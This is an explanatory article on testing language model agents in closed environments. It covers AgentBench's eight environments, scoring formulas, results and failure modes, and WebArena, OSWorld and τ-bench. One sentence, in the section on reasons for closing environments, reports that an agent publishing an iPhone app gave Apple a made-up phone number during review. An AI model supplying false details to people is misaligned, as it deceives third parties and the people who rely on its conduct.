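# Testing language model agents in closed environments: AgentBench and its successors

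## What is a closed environment, and why test agents in one?

A closed environment, also called a sandbox, is a self-contained setting for testing artificial intelligence (AI) agents. It might be a working copy of an online shop, a desktop computer or a company's customer database. The evaluators control all of it and can reset it to a known starting state. They give a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a task to do in the environment and then check whether it completed the task.

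Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested 27 language models in eight such environments in *AgentBench*. Other groups followed with OSWorld (desktop computers), τ-bench (customer service) and many other benchmarks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that decisions about funding, regulation and safety investment increasingly rest on benchmark measurements.

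### Agents and exams

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition of an agent as a system that sits inside an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, and so affects what it will sense later. A language model fits this definition once it runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads an observation, such as the text of a web page, chooses an action, such as pressing a button, and receives the result as its next observation.

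A language model by itself only produces text. Other software has to assemble the prompt, carry out the clicks or commands the model writes, record earlier steps and stop the attempt if it runs too long. This software is called the scaffold, or harness. Wang and colleagues divide an agent's architecture into four modules, for its role, memory, planning and actions. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even where a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

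In many tests of language models, the model answers each question on a fixed list once, and a program compares the answers with a key. The model's answers have no effect on the questions that follow. When an agent carries out a task, each action can change what it is able to do later. A wrong click at the third step can put the right page out of reach at the tenth, although the agent may notice the mistake and go back. Two agents can also finish the same job by different routes. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) describes fixed datasets as cheaper and simpler to run, but too coarse for the range of responses an agent may give. To see how an agent handles the consequences of its actions, evaluators need a setting that responds to those actions.

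### One task, turn by turn

AgentBench includes a household environment, a text-only simulation of rooms and objects. Liu and colleagues give a short example in which the agent must put a spray bottle on the toilet. The first observation places the agent in the middle of a bathroom and lists four cabinets, a countertop, two sinks, the toilet and a few other fixtures, but no spray bottle.

The model writes a brief plan (search the cabinets first) and an action (go to cabinet 1). The scaffold passes the action to the simulator, which returns a new observation listing a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. The agent moves on to cabinet 2 and finds it closed. It opens the door, which changes the state of the simulated room, and the next observation lists a candle and a spray bottle. The agent takes the spray bottle, walks to the toilet and puts it down. The simulator checks after every action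 whether the goal has been met. The goal is met after the sixth action, so the run ends and counts as a success.

AgentBench also stops an attempt and marks it as failed if the agent reaches the maximum number of actions or produces the same output three times in a row. An invalid action doesn't change the room, and the agent receives only a message that nothing happened.

A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. Here, the simulator is the grader. The success rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as completed.

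In other environments the agent itself decides when to stop. One example from AgentBench's operating-system environment asks how many files the directory /etc contains. The agent lists the directory, finds the output truncated, switches to a command that counts the entries, reads 220 and submits that number. The checking scripts run after the submission ends the run, and all of them must exit without an error for the attempt to succeed. An agent fails if it exceeds the round limit, which is eight by default. The command in this example also counts subdirectories, so 220 is correct only if "files" includes them, and whoever writes the checking script has to decide whether it does.

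### The formal description

Liu and colleagues define the interactive evaluation of an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning (the training of a system by trial and reward). It has six parts, which they write as (S, A, T, R, U, O). Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, use the same six parts for a simulated online shop and spell each of them out, so the shop makes a good guide to the symbols:

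- S is the set of states, meaning every condition the environment can be in. A state in WebShop is a web page: the search page, a page of results, a product's page or a page of further details.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent. It can type a search on the search page and press buttons on the others.
- T is the transition function, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Pressing a product's title on the results page leads to that product's page.
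- R is the reward function. WebShop gives a score between 0 and 1 when the agent presses "Buy".
- U is the set of instructions. Crowdworkers wrote 12,087 shopping requests for WebShop.
- O is the set of observations, or what the agent gets to see. Here that is the instruction and the contents of the current page.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent sees an observation, which may leave out much of the state. The spray bottle was in cabinet 2 from the start, but the agent had to open the door to find out. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a player who finds a locked blue chest. The description is the same whether or not the player picked up a blue key earlier.

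An agent chooses each action based on its history. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the history at step t as hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₜ), a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. They write the agent's policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of each possible action given that history. For a language model, the history is mostly text in the prompt, which is limited in length. AgentBench's scaffold allowed about 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond that, it kept the opening instruction, dropped the oldest turns and inserted a note of how many messages were missing.

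The reward needs a closer look, because a success rate throws part of it away. WebShop computes it as follows:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

For example, a shopper might request black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The request contains two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the divisor is 4. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles for 80 dollars earns 3/4, or 0.75. The purchase still counts as a failure in the success rate, because only a reward of exactly 1 is a success. The average reward can therefore be much higher than the success rate. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained had an average reward of 62.4 on a scale of 100 but completed only 28.7% of its tasks. Human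 experts averaged 82.1 and completed 59.6%.

### From recorded pages to the live web

Test settings differ in how much of this machinery the evaluators control. Recordings are at one end of the range. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of about 2,000 tasks from 137 websites, stores snapshots of the pages that human annotators visited and the actions they took. *OS Agents* (2025) classes such settings as static. The agent can see only saved pages and its actions change nothing, so a recording is hardly an environment in the strict sense of the six-part definition. AgentBench adapts Mind2Web for one of its eight environments and scores each step by whether it matches the annotator's, so a sensible detour counts as an error.

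A self-hosted copy is a working website on the evaluators' own machines. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store. They used the kind of open-source software that real sites run on and filled it with data from real sites. The sites come in Docker containers, which are packages that run the same way on any computer, with scripts that return every site to the same initial state. Pages in environments of this kind change only in response to the agent's actions, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out.

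Some software is too large or too proprietary to copy. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for IT requests, orders and personnel records. Its 33 types of task run on real cloud instances of the product, which ServiceNow offers free to developers. For many of the tasks, the grader queries the instance's database to check what the agent entered. Evaluators have the instance to themselves, but ServiceNow keeps updating the platform, so Drouin and colleagues wrote a script for each task that completes it automatically. The scripts help maintainers find and repair tasks that an update breaks.

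The live-web test is at the far end, with the agent working on real public websites that the evaluators do not control. WebVoyager, from 2024, has 300 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon and Booking. Kapoor and colleagues went further and had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention. They call this an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, messy task in a real setting that people assess by reading the agent's logs.

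### Reasons for closing the environment

The first reason to test agents in a closed environment is repeatability. An agent that deletes a review or posts to a forum changes the test for the next agent, and nobody can restore a public site exactly to its earlier state. In a closed environment, evaluators can reset the site, or discard the container and start a new one.

Fair comparison depends on keeping the environment the same. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because of CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep automated visitors out), unpredictable changes in content, and configuration changes. If a shop redesigns its checkout between March and June, a higher score in June may be due to a better agent or an easier page. Kapoor and colleagues add that the information on the internet keeps growing, so an agent may look up a solution to the task, and results from the same evaluation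 a year later are no longer comparable.

Owning the environment also makes automatic grading much easier. WebArena's programs can check a site's database for an order, however the agent placed it. An evaluator using somebody else's shop can see only what a customer sees. Automatic grading also makes large tests affordable. WebArena has 812 tasks, while the single App Store task cost about 1,000 dollars and also required expert reading.

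The last reason is to limit harm. Li and colleagues list cost, safety risks and privacy among the obstacles to letting models practise in the real world. In a mild example from the App Store experiment, the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number during the review process. In a closed environment, the false number would have been a row in a database, erased at the next reset.

Critics are right that controlling the environment makes a test less realistic. According to *OS Agents*, simulated environments are often too simple because they exclude unexpected conditions. Kapoor and colleagues argue that standardization itself is one of the things that limit a benchmark's value as evidence about the most capable systems. The changes that spoil a comparison between two agents are also part of what an assistant meets at work, so no design can exclude them and still test how an agent handles them.

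### The line to AgentBench

The oldest closed environments for language are text games. In Zork, a commercial game from 1980, the player types commands such as "open mailbox" and reads what happens. Zork is a single fixed game, and it was very hard for the learning systems of the 2010s. Côté and colleagues built TextWorld, which instead generates rooms, objects and quests at whatever difficulty the researcher sets. It also keeps an exact record of the hidden state, so a program can measure the player's progress.

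A separate line of work began on the web with *World of Bits* (2017), in which Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had agents operate web pages with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. According to a later summary with the same title, *World of Bits* (2022), the part known as MiniWoB has 100 small hand-built tasks, each with its own reward function and confined to a single page. For another part, FormWoB, the team saved the network traffic of four flight-booking sites and replayed it offline, an early form of the recorded page. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced a follow-up, MiniWoB++, which added randomness and varied wording so that an agent could not succeed by memorizing one sequence of clicks. OpenAI later gave the computer-use part of its ChatGPT agent the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent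 moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents each household task both as a text game and as a three-dimensional robotics simulation of the same rooms. This allowed the researchers to measure how well a skill transfers to a more realistic setting. Of the test tasks, 134 take place in rooms that the agent never saw in training. Agents trained only on text completed 35% of these unseen tasks in the text version and 10% in three dimensions.

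WebShop contains 1.18 million real products from Amazon and shopping requests that crowdworkers wrote in their own words. A purchase can take several searches and some backtracking between pages, but WebShop still scores every purchase automatically.

Researchers used all of these environments largely to train agents, usually one agent per environment. Yao and colleagues, for instance, trained their shopping agents on human demonstrations and with reinforcement learning. For AgentBench, Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models without further training. They gave the models written instructions and usually a worked example, and ran the same models through all eight environments with one common toolkit. They adapted three of the eight from ALFWorld, WebShop and Mind2Web.

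## How does AgentBench work, and what did it find?

AgentBench has two published versions. The 2023 preprint covers 27 models. For the 2024 version, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Liu and colleagues added two newer models, claude-3 and glm-4, and cut the web-browsing test from 177 tasks to 100. This version, whose figures supersede the preprint's, has 1,014 test tasks and 269 development tasks. Running the test set takes about 11,000 model calls, roughly as many as MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, requires.

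### The eight environments

Liu and colleagues built five of the environments themselves (the operating system, database, knowledge graph, card game and lateral thinking puzzles) and adapted the other three (household, web shopping and web browsing). The table gives their estimate of how many turns one task takes.

| Environment | Sample task | Allowed actions | Score | Turns | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
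| Operating system | Make all files in a directory read-only, except the user's own | Run shell commands, submit an answer, declare the job finished | Success rate | 8 | 144 |
| Database | Find how many medals the United States won | Run SQL commands, submit an answer | Success rate | 5 | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to Hurricane Marie that hit eastern North America | Call seven query tools, name the final answer | F1 | 15 | 150 |
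| Card game | Defeat a rival team of four fish | Pick a fish, a move and a target; guess an enemy's identity | 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate | 30 | 20 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Work out why a man killed himself after eating turtle soup | Ask yes-or-no questions | Share of key points guessed | 25 | 50 |
| Household | Put a pan on the dining table | Choose from a list of actions | Success rate | 35 | 50 |
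| Web shopping | Buy a queen-size bedspread set in redwood for under 70 dollars | Search, click | Average reward | 5 | 200 |
| Web browsing | Find a recent forum post with over 10,000 upvotes and upvote it | Choose a page element, then click, type or select | Share of correct steps | 10 | 100 |

The operating-system tasks run in a real Ubuntu Linux shell. Eight annotators with a background in programming created about half of them. They picked challenging questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and wrote set-up and checking scripts for them, which took about two hours per problem. Most of the other tasks are questions that gpt-4 generated, and the team kept only those whose reference solution passed the checks. gpt-4 got the top score in this environment, where it was tested partly on questions it had generated.

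The database is MySQL, a common database program. In some tasks, the agent has to look up information, and the grader compares its answer with a key. In others, the agent has to insert or update rows. The grader then computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the table's contents) and compares it with the hash the correct command would produce. The three types of task (lookup, insert and update) count equally in the success rate.

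A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a rocket engine and its designer. AgentBench uses Freebase, which has over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, far too many to put in a prompt. One example asks who designed a rocket engine that burns kerosene and runs on a gas-generator cycle. The agent looks up the engines with that cycle, then the engines that burn kerosene, finds which engines are in both sets and follows the "designed by" link. Every question needs at least five tool calls, and the agent may make at most 15. The F1 score combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the agent returned. If there are four correct answers and the agent returns only two of them, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

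The card game, Aquawar, comes from a 2021 student contest at Tsinghua University. The model plays against a simple program. Each side has a team of fish with different attacks and defenses, and the side with more survivors wins. In one variant, each player also tries to guess the hidden identities of the other side's fish, and a correct guess injures the whole enemy team. Liu and colleagues tested every model with and without the guessing and averaged the two results.

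In the puzzles, gpt-3.5-turbo, which was also one of the models tested, acts as the host. It is given the full story and answers the agent's questions with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". It also judges which of the story's key points the agent has guessed, using a list it made beforehand. AgentBench found this automatic host about as good as a human judge on the main measure, but sometimes more lenient on two secondary measures, especially toward open models.

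The shopping figure is WebShop's average reward, not its success rate. The web browsing task is easier than it sounds because a small language model first picks the ten most likely elements on the recorded page, and the agent chooses among them in multiple-choice questions. For this task, Liu and colleagues report the percentage of correct steps because even the best models finished fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

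### The toolkit and the prompt

Liu and colleagues split AgentBench's test program into three parts that exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol browsers use. A task server runs the environments, an agent server runs the model, and an evaluation client connects the two. To test a new model, a researcher only has to put it behind an HTTP address. The complex environments come as Docker images, and each task has its own worker process, so one environment's software can't interfere with another's. Earlier test programs for agents mostly served one environment and ran everything on one machine.

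The client also selects which runs to start by treating them as a flow from models to tasks, limited by the number of free workers on each side. A standard algorithm finds the largest possible flow, and the client starts that many runs. It repeats the calculation as workers become free, and it can resume an evaluation after an interruption.

The prompt is formatted as a chat, with the instructions and observations as the user's turns. It usually includes one worked example, but web browsing has three. The agent gets a single attempt, without voting over several answers or reflecting on an earlier failure, because Liu and colleagues wanted to test the cheapest and most common way of deploying an agent. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most likely next token, to make the results reproducible.

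The scaffold limits the history to 3,500 tokens. Because each model divides text into tokens differently, the scaffold uses a common counting rule. A word of n letters counts as n/6 tokens, rounded up, and any other visible character counts as one. "Countertop", with ten letters, counts as two. The limit rarely mattered in runs that ended normally, which had a median length of 1,850 tokens and six turns. It mattered more in long, failing runs, where an agent that loses its early turns may no longer have a record of which cabinets it has searched.

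### Working out the overall score

Models scored far higher in shopping than in the puzzles, so a plain average of the eight scores would mostly have reflected the easier tests. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues divided each score by the average that all models achieved in that environment, and then took the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂ + … + s₈/m₈) ÷ 8

Here s is the model's score in an environment and m is the average there. A model that was exactly average everywhere would get 1. For gpt-4 the calculation goes as follows:

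| Environment | gpt-4's score | Average of all models | Score ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

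The last column adds up to 32.06, and a division by 8 gives 4.01.

The method replaces one imbalance with another, because a point now counts for more in tasks with lower average scores. An extra point raises the total by 0.036 in the puzzles (1 ÷ (8 × 3.5)) but by only 0.004 in shopping (1 ÷ (8 × 30.7)). A puzzle point therefore counts almost nine times as much (30.7 ÷ 3.5 = 8.8), although there are only 50 puzzles and a language model judges them. The puzzle average is only 3.5 because many models guessed almost nothing, and 11 of the 29 scored zero.

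The overall score can rank models differently from a plain average. Google's chat-bison-001 averages 20.5 over the eight environments, and Anthropic's claude-instant averages 19.7. But claude-instant has the higher overall score, 1.60 to 1.39, mainly because it scored 12.6 in the puzzles, where chat-bison-001 scored 4.4.

Liu and colleagues fixed the eight averages so that later models could be compared with the first ones. The averages therefore describe the 27 models of 2023, 19 of which were open models with mostly very low scores. Scores from claude-3 and glm-4 did not affect them.

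### Results in 2023 and 2024

gpt-4 had the best score in six of the eight environments. The exceptions were the database, where claude-3 reached 51.7, and shopping, where gpt-3.5-turbo led with 64.1. Liu and colleagues took gpt-4's 78% in the household as a sign that it was practically usable there. That is 39 successes in 50 tasks, few enough for luck to shift the figure by several points. Overall, they judged that even gpt-4 was not yet a practically usable agent.

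claude-3 came next with 3.11, followed by glm-4 with 2.89. The commercial models averaged 2.15 and the open models 0.51. (The figure of 2.15 leaves out the two late additions, and with them the average is 2.32.) The best open model, codellama-34b, scored 0.96, below the weakest commercial one, text-davinci-002, at 1.25. The team had tested no open model with more than 70 billion parameters, so the comparison says little about open models as such.

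Liu and colleagues also looked for causes, but the evidence for these is thinner. The preprint's summary recommends training on code as a way to improve agents, but by 2024 they called its effect ambivalent. They compared the codellama models, which had extra training on code, with the llama-2 models they derive from. At 13 billion parameters, codellama scored higher than llama-2 at shopping (43.8 against 25.3) but lower in the card game (0.0 against 26.4). The researchers suggested that training on code helps with fixed procedures and may harm general thinking. But the card game has only 20 test tasks, and a model that keeps writing its moves in the wrong form loses automatically, so codellama's zero may have little to do with strategy.

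AgentBench also recommends training on high-quality conversation data. llama-2-13b and vicuna-13b are the same size and start from the same base, and vicuna's makers trained it further on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. vicuna-13b scored 0.93 overall, against 0.77 for llama-2-13b. Its lead depends on the puzzles, where it scored 8.0 and llama-2-13b scored 0.0. Without the puzzles, the same calculation puts llama-2-13b ahead, 0.88 to 0.74. That result depends heavily on the card game, so two small, noisy tests decide which model comes out ahead.

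### How the runs ended

Liu and colleagues also recorded how each run ended:

- Completed: the run ended normally, whether or not the result was right.
- Task limit exceeded: the agent used up its turns or kept repeating itself.
- Invalid format: the scaffold could not read the reply.
- Invalid action: the reply was readable but asked for something the environment did not allow.
- Context limit exceeded: the history was too long for the model, which happened only with two older OpenAI models.

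Agents finished runs far more often than they succeeded at the task. In the operating system environment, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so when an agent submitted an answer or declared the job finished, it was usually wrong.

The most frequent cause of failure was reaching the task limit, which ended 82.5% of runs in the puzzles and 67.9% in the knowledge graph. Runs that hit the limit lasted 25.5 turns on average, and in over 90% of them the agent had produced two nearly identical replies within ten turns, which suggests that a little more time would rarely have helped.

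One household task shows how such a loop develops. The agent has to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. gpt-4 searched four cabinets, both sinks and the toilet, then wrote that there was no soap in the room. When the simulator returned only "Nothing happens", gpt-4 checked the countertop, found the soap there, washed it and put it back. gpt-3.5-turbo opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The simulator replied that cabinet 1 was closed. gpt-3.5-turbo apologized, opened cabinet 1 again and repeated the same steps until the run ended.

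The model had lost track of its plan, as Liu and colleagues point out, but the scaffold may have contributed. In the household task, when the agent's output doesn't have a valid form, the scaffold substitutes the permitted action with the most similar wording. An agent standing at cabinet 1 may not be able to examine cabinet 2. If the scaffold changed the request to "examine cabinet 1", that would explain the odd reply, and the agent couldn't have known about the change.

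Invalid actions were most common in this environment, at 64.1% of runs. Invalid formats ended 53.3% of runs in the database, 38.5% in the card game and 17.2% in shopping. They ended no runs in the other five environments.

### What the format failures say about the test

How often a run fails on format depends on how the scaffold handles malformed replies, so the zeros in those five environments don't mean that the models always followed the required format there. According to the database prompt, a reply that matches none of the expected patterns fails immediately. The card game gives the agent five chances to produce a legal move, and the household scaffold repairs the reply.

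Even gpt-4 sometimes failed to follow the required output format. In one database task, it had to change the capacity of a team called the Princeton Tigers to 45,000. It explained what SQL's UPDATE command does, gave a general template and named the right table, column and value, but it never wrote the command itself or the "Action" label that the scaffold required. Liu and colleagues suspect that models learn presentation habits in training that override a task's instructions.

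This may help explain why gpt-4 scored below gpt-3.5-turbo on the database tasks, 32.0 to 36.7. gpt-4 did better on questions (32% against 21%) and insertions (32% against 23%), and worse only on updates (32% against 66%). Because gpt-3.5-turbo had helped write the original tasks, the researchers checked for bias by having claude-2 rewrite a small batch. On the rewritten updates, gpt-4 scored 66% and gpt-3.5-turbo 92%. The researchers found the unchanged order reassuring, but gpt-4's score had doubled, so it must have depended on something other than knowledge of SQL.

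Counting format failures is reasonable when the interface is fixed, because a program can't use an agent whose output it can't read. Commercial models also made fewer of these errors than open ones (6.0% of runs against 10.4%), so the errors do reflect a real difference between models. The case for counting them is weaker when developers can change the interface. Many newer models support structured tool calls (also known as function calling), in which the developer defines each tool and its inputs in advance and the model fills in the fields. The scaffold then doesn't have to search a paragraph for an SQL command.

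*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran six of the eight environments this way, leaving out the operating system and the household. In the database environment, which kept its tools and grading rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7 to 63.3. Its trajectories suggest that most of the gain came from fewer unreadable replies. Llama-2-70B's score rose from 13.0 to 55.5, narrowing the gap between the models from 23.7 points to 7.8.

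Liu and colleagues were surprised in 2023 when Llama-2-70B scored 0.78 overall, hardly better than the much smaller Llama-2-13B at 0.77. They suggested that the larger model had either too little training data for its size or poor training in following instructions. In the rerun, Llama-2-70B's shopping score rose from 5.6 to 54.9, which favors the second explanation. But it took 21 steps per task, against 4.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the chance to try again may also have helped.

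Other scores fell. Llama-2-70B dropped from 21.3 to 0.6 in the card game and from 19.0 to zero in web browsing, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost almost eight points in shopping. Zhu and colleagues note that models as old as Llama-2-70B weren't trained to make tool calls and still make formatting mistakes with them. Their scaffold also uses a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Still, the database result is hard to explain by anything other than format. AgentBench's database score measured both writing SQL and following a text format, and for the weaker models the format probably mattered more than the SQL.

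### Later versions and scores

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues promised to keep the test tasks private, but with version 0.2 of the software they released the full data for the development and test sets. They also released a new framework, adjusted task settings and results for more models. Anyone could now check the tasks, but developers could also train models on them, knowingly or not.

*VisualAgentBench* (2024) applies the approach to models that accept images as input. Its tasks involve acting in simulated physical spaces, operating graphical interfaces, and visual design, and it includes recorded trajectories for training. Other researchers reuse individual AgentBench environments. For example, *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) uses the card game, operating system and database environments to study how assigning a role to an agent affects its performance.

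The main revision is AgentBench-FC (short for "function calling"). Several members of the original team describe it in *AgentRL*, a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). AgentBench-FC keeps five of the original environments (operating system, database, knowledge graph, household and web shopping) and converts them to structured tool calls. Each environment runs in a container, and a central controller can manage thousands of runs at once. This is more capacity than an evaluation needs, but it makes AgentBench-FC suitable for training.

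Without training on the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 58.2% in its thinking mode, GPT-5 averaged 52.2% and GPT-4o averaged 39.6%. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, rose from 37.2% to 70.4% after Zhang and colleagues trained it in the five environments. A trained version with 3 billion parameters reached 60.0%, higher than every commercial model they tested.

It is unclear how far such gains carry over to other tasks. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on the database environment scored 73.9% there but 0.2% in the household environment, down from 8.7% before training. Training the 32-billion-parameter model in all five environments raised its score on BFCL, a separate test of function calling, only from 59.9 to 61.4. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* (2026) uses AgentBench environments to test whether trained agents learn the meaning of a task or only its interface.

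These averages can't be compared with gpt-4's 4.01, because they are plain averages over five environments and the shopping figure is now a success rate. Comparing scores within a single environment is almost as unreliable. In the household environment, GPT-5 got 65.4% and GPT-4o 28.3%, both below the 78% of the 2023 gpt-4. The newer models are very unlikely to be worse at household tasks, and a difference in prompts may explain the gap. In 2023, every household task came with a worked example, whereas Zhang and colleagues mention one in this environment only for a small model that could not otherwise produce valid calls.

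The rerun by Zhu and colleagues gives scores for four newer models. The table lists these scores beside gpt-4's original ones, which come from the old interface.

| Environment | gpt-4 (original) | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 32.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 71.3 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 44.0 | 72.7 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 29.1 |
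| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 32.3 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 12.6 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 32.0 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 26.6 | 36.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

Only the database scores improved as clearly as one would expect over these years, and the old text format had done the most damage in that environment. The web browsing test still counts sensible detours as errors, so a better agent may not score higher. The puzzle results are newly complicated because Gemini-3-Flash, which judged every test that needed a language model as grader, also has the highest puzzle score.

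Some of the old failures persisted with the new interface. Across all the benchmarks in the rerun, unreadable replies made up 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures and 16.9% of Gemini-3-Flash's. In the puzzles, Gemini-3-Flash read about 1.5 million tokens per task, 34 times as many as GPT-5-mini. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash kept returning to earlier lines of reasoning and rewording questions it had already tried, sometimes in a runaway loop.

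## How are websites, computers and customers rebuilt inside a test?

AgentBench spreads its tasks over eight environments, while four other benchmarks each copy one kind of workplace in more detail. WebArena copies a group of websites, OSWorld a desktop computer, τ-bench a customer service desk and Terminal-Bench a command line. Their builders had to choose what to copy and how to reset it after each attempt.

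### WebArena: working copies of websites

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to copy by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They copied four main sites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad, an offline copy of Wikipedia and some user manuals, because people often use these in the middle of a task.

The code-sharing site is a copy of GitLab, and the shop runs on Adobe Magento, a platform for online stores. The data is a sample from real sites, with about 90,000 products, 300 code repositories and 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities. The agent starts logged in to an account with a history. In the shop, for example, it acts for a customer who has placed more than 35 orders in two years, so a task can be to find out when the customer last bought shampoo.

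Some things are missing. The map covers only the northeastern United States, to save storage space, and the sites have no other users.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves as templates with blanks, using ChatGPT for ideas. One template, for example, asks for an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. Filling in the blanks turned 241 templates into 812 tasks, so the tasks are less varied than 812 separately written ones would be. Still, two tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. Making a personal copy of one GitLab project is simple, but copying all of Facebook's projects means repeating the same steps many times. Of 61 templates analysed, GPT-4 solved every version of the task for only four.

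In one task, the agent must post a question asking whether the user needs a car in New York City. The evaluators first start the sites from their original Docker images. The agent then receives the request, the current page's address and content, the list of open tabs and its own previous action. In the main experiments, it received the page as an accessibility tree, a compact text outline in which every element has a number. To press the "Add to Cart" button on a shop page, the agent writes "click [1582]". It can also type, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address, and it can take up to 30 steps.

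For this task, the agent has to find the New York forum, write a post, submit it and then declare that it has finished. A program then finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". The rest of the wording is up to the agent. Resetting a site afterwards takes between a few seconds and a minute. Tasks that only look up information don't change the site, so they don't need a reset.

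In lookup tasks, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, checks for certain words or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. A few tasks are deliberately impossible. In one, the agent must find the shop's phone number, which the site doesn't list, so the correct response is "N/A".

### OSWorld: a desktop computer

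An agent in WebArena works only in a browser. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes tasks that involve several programs, such as copying figures from a web page into a spreadsheet. The agent uses a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software on another computer. The virtual machine runs the Ubuntu version of Linux with ordinary programs, including Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP.

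OSWorld uses real programs, so its main simplification is in which programs it includes. Xie and colleagues mostly chose free, open-source ones because their files and settings are easier for a grader to reach, whereas many offices use Microsoft's programs. OSWorld has another 43 tasks for Windows, but users have to activate the software themselves for copyright reasons.

A virtual machine can save a snapshot of its complete state and return to it at any time. Each snapshot takes up gigabytes, so instead of saving one for every task, OSWorld restores a shared snapshot and then runs the task's set-up script, which may download files, open programs and resize windows. The 369 tasks have 302 different starting states. Many tasks begin in the middle of a job, with a document already open, since that is often when people want help.

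In one task, the agent has to delete the cookies (small records a website leaves in the browser) that Amazon has stored in Chrome. After set-up, the agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree of the desktop, or both. It replies with a line of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys. For example, "click(300, 540)" clicks the point at those coordinates. The agent can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of the tasks. In the original experiments, the agent had 15 steps.

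When the agent stops, one function fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine and another checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. This checks the end state, so the agent may use any menu or shortcut. A spreadsheet task needs a different check, so Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions, compared with five in WebArena by their count.

OSWorld is not completely closed. The answers to some tasks change over time, such as how often other researchers have cited a paper. For these, the grader fetches the current value from the internet when it checks the result. A change to an outside website can therefore break such a task even if the test itself stays the same.

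The tasks come from help forums, how-to sites, video tutorials and online courses, and 84 come from other benchmarks. The team found too few multi-program tasks online, so it wrote many of those itself. Two authors other than the task's writer then attempted each task, and the team corrected unclear instructions and faulty checks. Evaluators now commonly run 361 of the 369 tasks.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench: a customer

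In WebArena and OSWorld, the agent gets the whole request at the start. In customer service, an agent has to find out what the customer wants, and company rules may forbid the request. *τ-bench* (short for "tool-agent-user"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in such conversations. Its agent works with text messages and a set of tools instead of web pages.

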